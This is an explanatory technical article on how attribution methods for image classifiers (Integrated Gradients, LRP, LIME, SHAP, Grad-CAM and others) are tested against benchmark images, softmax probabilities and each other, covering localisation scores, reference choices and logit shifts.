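# Testing explanation methods for image classifiers: benchmark images, output probabilities and agreement with other explainers

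## What attribution methods compute and why they are hard to test

An attribution method estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the result is usually a heatmap whose colours mark the regions that raised or lowered the score of a class. Engineers use these maps to check whether a classifier recognises an object by the object itself or by something that tends to appear beside it. Dozens of methods exist, and they often give different maps for the same prediction. People who propose a new method commonly support it with two consistency checks on benchmark images. They compare the contributions with the classifier's output probabilities, and the maps with those of established methods. How strongly passing these checks supports a method depends on what the methods calculate, which varies.

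### Logits, probabilities and contributions

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels supplies 784 of them. From these the network computes one unnormalised score per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function then exponentiates all the logits and scales them so that they sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the logits are 4 for "boat", 2 for "train" and 1 for "horse". Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the softmax probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The probability of "boat" depends on all three logits, so it can rise because the logit for "train" has fallen, even if the logit for "boat" stays the same.

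An attribution belongs to one image and one of these outputs, written $f(x)$ below, so the same photograph has one attribution for "boat" and another for "train". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector with one entry per input feature. Each entry is that feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a reference image $x'$, called the baseline, which represents "nothing present". An entry is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

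### The explainers that recur

Explainers, the methods that produce attributions, are easiest to compare on a network small enough to work out by hand. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with two inputs. Its output equals the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1 for larger sums. With two pixels as inputs, both at 1, the output is 1, and either pixel alone would have been enough to produce it.

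Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, $\phi_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$, or its absolute value. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network and requires no reference image. The derivative measures how a tiny change to the pixel would affect the output, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributed to the output. In the two-pixel network, the output is flat around the input, so both derivatives are zero, which is known as the saturation problem.

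Integrated Gradients avoids it by starting from the reference image, moving in a straight line to the actual image, and accumulating the derivatives on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the derivative of the output with respect to pixel $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the reference and approximate the integral with 20 to 300 calls to the network. On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each pixel receives ½. The contributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, but they depend on the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), where the contributions are ½ and ½ with the reference (0, 0) but 0 and 1 with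 the reference (1, 0).

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also score pixels, but they pass the output back through the network layer by layer and divide it among each neuron's inputs. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the image and the reference image and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two runs. It uses the ratio of these finite differences in place of a derivative. In the two-pixel network, the sum changes by 2 and the output by 1, so the ratio is ½ and each pixel again receives ½. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed LRP, the older method, as a pixel-by-pixel decomposition of a classifier's output. The user supplies no reference image. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, the original LRP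 rules amount, up to a scaling factor, to multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient, which brings back the problem of saturation.

LIME treats the classifier as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) sets out its three steps for images. A segmentation algorithm first cuts the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. The program then makes many copies of the image with random superpixels greyed out and records the classifier's probability for each copy. Finally it fits a linear model to those records, choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

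$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

Here $z'$ lists which superpixels the copy $z$ retains, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives copies close to the original more influence. The weights are the attributions, and a penalty keeps the number of non-zero weights small. LIME needs a fill value, the grey that replaces the missing patches, but not a complete reference image. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME cannot explain some behaviour. For example, the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain why a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

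SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $d$ features in all,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

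The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. In the two-pixel network, the first pixel added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each pixel's value is ½. The number of subsets in the exact sum doubles with each additional feature, so Kernel SHAP estimates the sum from a sample of subsets. It uses a regression like LIME's, but with weights that recover the Shapley values. The features may be pixels or superpixels, and absent features take their values from a reference image or from other images.

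Grad-CAM works inside the network, on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each feature map $A^k$ is a small grid that records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map by the average gradient of the class's logit over its $Z$ grid cells, add the maps up, and set negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

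The method needs no reference image. For the networks VGG and AlexNet, it produces a 14 by 14 grid, which the software stretches to the size of the photograph. The map omits all evidence against the class.

Occlusion is the most direct method. It covers a patch of pixels with a fill value and takes the drop in the output as the patch's contribution. If it covers one pixel at a time in the two-pixel network, the output doesn't change, so both pixels score 0. *RISE* (2018) replaces the single patch with many random masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing of the masks, a pixel's RISE score is the classifier's average output over the masks that keep that pixel. Because the score is an average rather than a difference, a pixel that the classifier ignores doesn't generally score 0. If the masks keep each pixel half the time, both pixels of the two-pixel network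 score 1, and a third pixel that the network ignored would score 0.75.

| Explainer | Features it scores | Stand-in for "absent" | The two pixels receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | pixels | none | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | pixels | reference image | ½ and ½ |
| DeepLIFT | pixels | reference image | ½ and ½ |
| LRP, original rules | pixels | none to choose | 0 and 0 |
| LIME | superpixels | fill value | ½ each with equal weights, less if near copies count more |
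| SHAP | pixels or superpixels | reference image or other images | ½ and ½ |
| Grad-CAM | cells of feature maps | none | not applicable |
| Occlusion | patches of pixels | fill value | 0 and 0 |
| RISE | pixels, through coarse masks | fill value | 1 and 1 |

The same pixel can reasonably score 0 because removing it changes nothing, ½ because it shares the credit equally, or 1 because it would have been enough on its own.

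### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that evaluations of explanations often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. They write about language models, but the distinction matters at least as much for images, because people already have an opinion about where the object in an image is.

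A classifier may not rely on the parts of an image that a person would consider important. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers trained on the PASCAL VOC photographs, a benchmark with 20 object classes. One was a neural network, and the other was an older Fisher-vector classifier, which summarises local image descriptors and feeds them to a linear model. Both did well on boats, with an average precision of 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher-vector classifier. The LRP maps for the network followed the outline of the boat. The maps for the Fisher-vector classifier highlighted the water at the bottom of the picture and gave sails and hulls negative values where they hid the water. The Fisher-vector classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". *Towards Explainable Artificial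 Intelligence* (2019) reports that it also recognised trains by the rails.

A faithful map of such a classifier has to highlight water. Anyone who expects to see a boat will think that map is wrong, and would be misled by one that traced the hull. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. They extend the objection to labels that people supply, and so to a common test for image explainers, which checks whether the map falls inside a box that someone has drawn around the object. In a test of this kind by Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM located the object with an error of 56.5%, against 61.1% for gradient saliency. That result is useful for finding objects, but as a measure of faithfulness the test would penalise a correct map of the boat classifier.

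People also do not reliably draw the right conclusion from a faithful map. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for sale. Across three explainers, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a classifier that relied on backgrounds, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound one. Most participants noticed that the first classifier's maps highlighted unexpected regions, but some recommended it anyway.

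### Model error or explainer error

Testing whether an attribution map is faithful requires a reference to compare it with, and for a trained network there usually isn't one. People can mark where the boat is, but not how much a given pixel contributed to a logit. That information is recorded only in the network's weights, and reducing them to one number per pixel is the task the explainer is being tested on. Even complete knowledge of the model may not determine the correct attributions, as the two-pixel network shows.

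If a map for the class "boat" highlights water, the classifier may therefore rely on water, or the explainer may have put the credit in the wrong place. A tester could paint the water grey and see whether the score for "boat" collapses. A collapse would suggest that the classifier relies on water, but the network could also be reacting to a large grey area unlike anything in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues say that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish artefacts of altering the image from faults in the model or faults in the explainer, so they argued for their method from axioms instead.

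A well-chosen edit can sometimes show whether a classifier relies on what a map highlights. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC carried a copyright watermark near the bottom left corner, and the LRP maps of the Fisher-vector classifier highlighted it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the watermark from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the prediction of a neural network used as a control did not change. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled it a horse. Few maps highlight something that can be removed or added with such a small edit.

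### A typical validation: L-Shapley and C-Shapley

Most new explainers have less to be tested against. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) is typical in how it tests its two methods, which approximate the Shapley value with less computation. L-Shapley considers only sets of features within a small neighbourhood of the feature being scored, and C-Shapley narrows these to connected sets.

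For images, the group reduced two standard benchmarks to two classes each. From MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they took the 3s and 8s, and a small convolutional network classified 99.7% of the test images correctly. From CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs, they took deer and horses, and a larger network reached 96.1%. They treated each pixel as one feature and used the average pixel strength as the reference. Each explainer could query the classifier four times per pixel, or 3,136 times for a digit. The group then masked the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell on average over 1,000 test images. They judged an explanation better if the log-odds fell more steeply.

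C-Shapley outperformed gradient saliency, Kernel SHAP and another sampling estimate of the Shapley value on both datasets. The comparison excluded L-Shapley because it would have needed nearly 16,000 queries per image to score single pixels, so the evidence for L-Shapley comes only from text. It also excluded LIME because LIME scores superpixels. The comparison with gradient saliency was somewhat uneven. C-Shapley explained the log probability of the predicted class, which is close to the quantity that the test measured. Gradient saliency ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and ignored its sign, so its top-ranked pixels could include some that counted against the class, and masking those can raise the log-odds.

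The paper also evaluates the explanations by visual inspection. C-Shapley's top pixels cluster in and around the digits. In the animal pictures, they cover parts of the head and body that distinguish deer from horses, and also a person riding a horse. The first two observations concern how plausible the explanations look. The rider is harder to judge, because a classifier that only has to separate horses from deer might well use riders as evidence, and we can't tell from the picture alone whether this one did.

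Anyone who repeats such an experiment first has to choose the images, the classifier, the features and the output to explain. The simplest check adds up the contributions and compares the total with the output. Removal tests, like the one Chen and colleagues ran, compare the contributions with the effect of removing pixels. A third check measures how closely the new maps resemble those of LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM. The most demanding check uses images or a model constructed so that the correct attribution is known in advance.

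## Choosing the images, the classifier and the features

An explainer that beats its rivals on one set of images may do worse than them on another. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) tested how well results from one dataset hold for others. They used eight datasets in three sizes: greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels (MNIST and FashionMNIST, which shows clothes), colour images of 32 by 32 (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN), and photographs of 224 by 224 (ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365). The classifiers were a small convolutional network for the first group, a 20-layer ResNet for the second and an 18-layer ResNet for the third. They took 256 correctly classified images from each dataset and explained the logits. Their table lists 17 attribution methods, though they give the number as 14 in the text.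 They graded the methods with 14 metrics, most of which measure how the output changes when pixels or patches are removed.

The group compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which averages the contributions DeepLIFT gives with several different reference images. This approximates Shapley values but multiplies the computation needed. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of the images for most metrics. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT scored better on most images for almost every metric. A stronger theoretical basis therefore doesn't guarantee a better score, and a tester who used only MNIST would have picked the method that did worse on ImageNet. The network changed along with the image size, so the study doesn't show which of the two caused the reversal.

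### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tests on small images take less computation. Covering each pixel in turn takes 784 calls to the network for an MNIST digit and 50,176 for a 224 by 224 photograph. *SVEA*, by Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis, uses even smaller inputs, in a benchmark of 5,000 signals of 40 points each that runs in minutes without a graphics card. At this scale, a tester can repeat runs, vary the settings and find programming errors before starting a large experiment.

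Passing a test on MNIST is weak evidence that an explanation method works, though. Gevaert and colleagues found that most methods beat a map of random numbers on nearly every metric on MNIST. On FashionMNIST, with the same image size and network design, Grad-CAM and its relatives did significantly worse than the other methods. They also replaced the network's weights with random numbers and recomputed each map, which should change the map. XRAI, a version of Integrated Gradients that scores whole regions, passed this test on MNIST but failed it on other datasets.

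On MNIST, where the background is black, Integrated Gradients with a black reference can only highlight the strokes of the digit, whatever the network has learned, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel. The map looks right even when it leaves out pixels the network uses. A network that separates 3s from 8s, for example, may well use the gaps on the left of the 3, where an 8 has ink. Suppose the brightness $x$ of one pixel in the gap affects the logit for "3" as $2 - 2x$. The pixel is black, so $x = 0$ and the logit is 2. The pixel's contribution is $(0-0)\times(-2) = 0$ with a black reference and $(0-1)\times(-2) = 2$ with a white one.

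A removal test that paints pixels black cannot expose the omission, because painting a black pixel black changes nothing. The gap would therefore appear unimportant in both the test and the map. Treating the digit's pixels as the correct answer, as some studies do, doesn't help either. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) points out that the model isn't guaranteed to ignore the background.

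CIFAR-10 has varied backgrounds, which makes this coincidence rarer. But its animals and vehicles usually fill much of the frame, so a map that merely highlights the centre will look sensible.

### Photographs and reference colours

ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs are closer to the images people want explained, but a black reference image hides evidence there too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels receive no attribution although they very likely contribute to the class "camera". Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the reference image gets a score near zero, but a reference can pass that check and still leave the camera's pixels without attribution.

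An explainer that uses a single-colour reference can't detect the importance of pixels that already have that colour. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) avoids this with expected gradients, a method that averages over reference images drawn from the dataset. The drawback is that the explainer then compares the input with typical other images instead of an image with nothing present. A tester who prefers a fixed reference can repeat the test with a second colour to see how much the result depended on the first.

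### Object masks and localisation scores

Some photographs come with a box around the object, and ImageNet-S adds masks that mark the object's exact pixels. These annotations allow localisation scores, which measure how well a map coincides with the object. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the common ones. The pointing game takes the highest-scoring pixel of each map and reports the share of images in which it falls inside the box. The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map:

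$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{object}} \phi_i}{\sum_{i} \phi_i}$$

where the contributions $\phi_i$ are non-negative. Intersection over union compares a box drawn around the map's highlighted region with the annotated box, dividing the area they share by the area they cover together.

The pointing game gives inflated scores to any map with a peak near the middle of the image. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that always pointing at the centre gives surprisingly high accuracy. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet-S images. They used five metrics: two for faithfulness and one each for localisation, stability under small changes to the image, and concentration of the map. They calculated that a random point would score about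 0.59 in the pointing game, because the boxes covered 59% of the image on average. They therefore added the energy-based score with exact masks, for which a random map scores 0.18.

| Explainer | ResNet-50: box / mask | Swin-B: box / mask | EfficientViT-B2: box / mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
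| Gradient saliency | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes its variance. With bounding boxes, Grad-CAM scores a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, but only about half of its map lies on the object. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since the first concerns a single pixel and the second the whole map. Grad-CAM's grid is also too coarse to trace an outline. Still, the 1.00 means only that the map's peak always fell inside a large central rectangle. The group also converted all contributions to absolute values before scoring, so a pixel that counted strongly against the class could register as a hit.

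Even a perfect mask contains no information about the classifier, so these scores measure localisation, not faithfulness. Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 80% of the images and on the background in the rest. Ignoring lucky hits, a perfectly faithful explainer would score 0.80 on the pointing game, while a program that finds objects without using the classifier would score 1.00. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) uses the pointing game but warns against making it the main criterion, since the score depends on the classifier as well as the explainer. It also argues, reasonably, that if established methods score highly with some classifier, that classifier probably does rely on the objects, so a much lower score from a new method needs an explanation. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) pairs the pointing game with a test that alters the image. If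 a map fails the pointing game but passes the other test, the classifier may be relying on something unexpected, like the one that recognised boats by the water.

### Medical images

Medical images test whether a result also holds for a different subject, and they are often the reason people want explanations. The evidence in them may be faint or spread out, and pixel-level annotations are scarce. Reference colours need particular care. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black reference for photographs of skin cancer because melanomas are dark and would therefore receive almost no attribution.

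*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, CVPR 2026 workshop) compared 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and ten sets from MedMNIST, a collection of medical classification tasks. The study used three networks and averaged each method's ranks over six metrics. With a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank (1 is best) of 2.67 on ImageNet and 7.78 on CT scans. No method led in every medical domain.

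These ranks are rough. The paper's supplement puts Grad-CAM at 4.50 on ImageNet and between 7.33 and 8.50 on the three CT sets, so its rank declines in both versions, but less in the supplement. Two of the six metrics have identical values in the supplement despite their different definitions, which in effect counts one result twice. On two of the medical sets, the ResNet-50 assigned almost every image to a single class, and those two metrics then gave all 11 methods a score of 0.500. The study required a test AUC of at least 0.80, but AUC measures how well the scores rank the images, and a model can rank them well while giving them all the same label. Counting the predictions per class before running any explainer would reveal the problem.

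### The architecture

The obvious classifier to test is the one whose predictions need explaining, but a claim that a method works in general requires tests on several classifiers of different designs. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their pointing game scores on each of eight networks and correlated the rankings between networks. The average correlation was 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Some of this disagreement comes from near-ties, since eight of the 11 methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 on that network.

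Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55 is too large for that. Grad-CAM assumes that each cell of the last feature map represents the corresponding part of the image, which is roughly true of a convolutional network. EfficientViT is a vision transformer, a network in which patches of the image exchange information through attention. It uses linear attention, a variant that lets every location draw on the whole image. The group found that its final feature map was much flatter than that of Swin-B, a transformer whose attention works within small windows, and they argue that this is why the peak lands in the wrong place. The classifier's behavior is a less likely cause, because Integrated Gradients and LIME both scored 0.90 on the same network. The eight networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

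Kowsar and colleagues found similar reversals. Across all their datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 but next to last on ViT-Base, a standard transformer, where Grad-CAM ranked first. Occlusion ranked first on CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions. They attribute the different rankings on ViT-Base and CLIP to training, arguing that the two models share one design. However, in the ImageNet models listed in the supplement, ViT-Base cuts the image into patches 16 pixels wide and CLIP into patches 32 pixels wide, so training was not the only difference.

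### Pixels or superpixels

Scoring single pixels makes no assumption about which pixels belong together, and it can reveal evidence as small as a thin line. But removing one pixel from a photograph barely changes the output. Grouping pixels into superpixels reduces some 50,000 features to perhaps 100, each large enough that removing it can noticeably change the output. Gevaert and colleagues removed random sets of features and correlated the change in output with the attributions. On large photographs, the results were much less noisy with superpixels than with pixels. But superpixels follow edges and colours, so they may group a decisive detail with irrelevant surroundings.

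The choice of features also favours some explainers. In the same study, methods with coarse maps (Grad-CAM, LIME, Kernel SHAP) did well on some metrics, and methods with fine maps (DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP) did well on others. A fair comparison converts all maps to the same features, and this conversion also affects how far explainers agree. The group averages the pixel values within each superpixel, but summing them can rank the superpixels differently. If one superpixel has 400 pixels with values of 0.001 and another has 50 pixels with values of 0.004, the second has the higher average but the first has the higher sum (0.4 against 0.2). The sum is the natural choice when the attributions are supposed to add up to the output.

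### How many images, and which predictions

The number of images depends on how much the scores vary from one image to the next. One of the faithfulness metrics that Nishankar and colleagues used had a standard deviation of about 0.23 between images. With $n$ images, the 95% margin around a method's average is

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.23}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which gives ±0.056 for 64 images, ±0.028 for 256 and ±0.014 for 1,000. The averages themselves ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, so 64 images would leave most differences in doubt. Using the same images for every explainer helps, because the tester can then compare scores image by image. More images cannot settle a ranking that changes with the classifier, though. Across the eight networks, a statistical test found no consistent difference between the methods on this metric (p = 0.57).

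Computing time also limits the number of images. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 0.03, so 1,000 images would take about three hours with Occlusion and half a minute with Grad-CAM. Gevaert and colleagues suggest a pilot on a few images (64 in their example) to discard metrics that rank the methods inconsistently, then a full run on more images (256 in their example). They also recommend scoring a random map or a simple edge detector as a baseline that any useful method should beat.

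Like them, Kowsar and colleagues used only correctly classified images, which avoids explaining near-random guesses. But this excludes the cases where people most need an explanation, and Kowsar and colleagues acknowledge that errors matter clinically. It also gives each classifier a different set of images, so comparisons between classifiers should use only the images that all of them classify correctly. If the test includes misclassified images, reporting their results separately keeps the average from hiding them.

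For a correctly classified image, the predicted and labelled classes are the same, but for an error the tester has to choose which one to explain. Explaining the predicted class shows why the classifier made that prediction and requires no label, while explaining the labelled class shows what the classifier used as evidence for the right answer. The choice can distort a localisation score. For example, if a photograph labelled "dog" also contains a ball and the classifier predicts "ball", a faithful map for the predicted class will miss the mask of the dog. Explaining the runner-up class as well shows whether the map depends on the class or highlights the same region for any class.

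## Choosing the output to explain: logit, probability or class difference

After choosing a class, the tester can explain its logit, its softmax probability, or the difference between its logit and those of its rivals. The same region can count for the class in one of the resulting maps and against it in another. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compares logit maps with probability maps. Similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, have similar logit maps but rather different probability maps. For one photograph whose top three classes were all types of elephant, the probability maps highlighted the ears as the feature that decided between them.

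### The gradient of a softmax probability

The difference follows from the softmax formula. Its logarithm is $\log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Differentiating this with respect to a pixel $x_i$ and multiplying by $p_c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients for all classes. Brightening a pixel raises the probability of "boat" only if it raises the logit for "boat" by more than this average. In the earlier example, the logits for "boat", "train" and "horse" are 4, 2 and 1. If brightening a pixel changes only the "train" logit, lowering it by 1 per unit of brightness, the pixel's gradient is 0 for the "boat" logit but 0.844 × 0.114 = 0.096 for the "boat" probability.

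The average includes class $c$ itself. Moving that term out of the sum separates the class from its rivals:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k\neq c}\alpha_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is rival $k$'s share of the probability not assigned to class $c$. The factor in front is 0.25 when $p_c$ is 0.5, about 0.01 when it is 0.99 and about 0.001 when it is 0.999, so probability gradients almost vanish as $p_c$ approaches 1. All pixels of an image share this factor, so it does not change their ranking, but it makes contribution sizes hard to compare between images. Very small gradients can also be lost to rounding error.

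Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same gradient and note that vanishing gradients mainly affect methods like Grad-CAM, which take the gradient only at the image itself. Integrated Gradients is less affected because it also uses gradients along the path from the reference image, where the network is usually less certain. They suggest the log probability as a third option, because its gradient is the gradient of the usual training loss with the sign reversed. In their preliminary tests, using it seldom changed the maps noticeably. This is expected for Grad-CAM, since the gradients of $p_c$ and $\log p_c$ differ only by the factor $p_c$, which is the same everywhere in the image. They saw a difference with a version of Grad-CAM that accumulates gradients along a path, where $p_c$ varies.

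The gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, is exactly the expression in brackets in the second formula, without the vanishing factor. Chen and colleagues measured the log-odds when they masked pixels.

Explainers that don't use gradients are also affected by the other classes if they use the class probability. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* describes an image with features of both a dog and a cat, divided into cells that the explainer masks in different combinations. The cell with the cat gets a low score for "dog" because showing it raises the probability of "cat" and so lowers the probability of "dog".

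### Adding the same amount to every logit

Adding a number $t$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+t}} = \frac{e^t e^{z_c}}{e^t\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same prediction as logits of 104, 102 and 101. The amount can also vary with the image $x$. If it is $t(x)$, each logit's gradient with respect to the input value $x_i$ changes by $\partial t/\partial x_i$. The probability gradients stay the same, because they depend on the difference between the class's logit gradient and the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, and both change by the same amount. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image and still have different logit attributions.

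Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a pair. They took a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet, added up the activations in the upper left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged. For a picture of a soccer ball, Grad-CAM computed from the logits highlighted the ball with the original network but the upper left corner with the altered one. With the altered network, it also highlighted that corner when they explained the class "maze" instead, and for a picture of a dog. Grad-CAM computed from the probabilities gave the same maps for both networks.

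Further training would not remove the alteration, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Anyone who repeats the experiment may get a different picture, because Grad-CAM as defined earlier averages each gradient over all cells. The logit map still changes, but the added term raises the weight of every feature map equally and doesn't by itself single out the corner.

The altered network's logits depend on the corner, so a map that highlights the corner may faithfully explain the logit, but it is a mistake to read the map as an explanation of the prediction. Because the network was deliberately altered, the demonstration also doesn't show how much of a shift ordinary training produces.

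In *How to Probe* (ICLR 2025), Gairola, Böhle and colleagues studied how the way the classification layer is trained affects explanations. They froze pretrained image networks and trained a new classification layer on top. They placed images of different classes in a grid and measured the share of an explainer's positive contributions that fell in the cell of the class being explained. In one example, they constructed two classification layers that differ by a shift and so give identical predictions. The LRP maps scored 65.7% with one and 11.9% with the other.

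They also compared two training losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, ignores the shift. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it penalises a network that raises the logits of wrong classes. With LRP on ResNet-50 networks, changing the loss raised the localisation score considerably:

| How the frozen network had learned | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
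|---|---|---|
| DINO (images without labels) | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 (images without labels) | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL (images without labels) | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP (images with captions) | 19% | 51% |

Integrated Gradients and LIME improved as well. On conventional networks, Grad-CAM and the product of pixel value and gradient did not improve consistently.

Gairola and colleagues suspect that the shift explains the poor scores under cross-entropy, but this experiment can't confirm it, because the two losses produce different classifiers, which may use different evidence. Ordinary training should also cause little shift. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k$ minus the target (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), and these derivatives sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the classes' weights in the last layer, and that average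 normally starts out small. The two equivalent layers are cleaner evidence because their predictions are identical.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, add that a large negative shift can turn every positive weight negative, which leaves a map blank if it omits negative values. They therefore train a copy of the classification layer with a binary loss and compute the maps from it, while the original layer still makes the prediction. To test the maps, they dimmed each image according to its map and measured how much confidence the classifier lost. The average loss fell from 46% to 19% for Grad-CAM with a ResNet-50 on bird photographs, but rose from 31% to 44% for CAM, a simpler method, with a VGG-16 on car photographs. Because the maps explain the copy, they are faithful to the prediction only as far as the two layers rely on the same evidence.

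### Features that raise a logit and lower the probability

A single feature can raise the logit of a class and lower its probability. Suppose there are three classes, and adding a feature changes their logits from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 2, 0). The first class's logit rises, but its softmax probability falls from about 0.33 to 0.24 because the second class's logit rises more.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
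|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit with the feature | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability without the feature | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability with the feature | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

The feature raises the logit of class 1 by 1 but lowers the probability of class 1 by about 0.09, because it is better evidence for class 2 than for class 1.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor and prove when it occurs. Write $\xi_k$ for the feature's effect on logit $k$. The feature is a weak positive contributor to class $c$ if

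$$1 < e^{\xi_c} < \sum_{k\neq c}\alpha_k e^{\xi_k}$$

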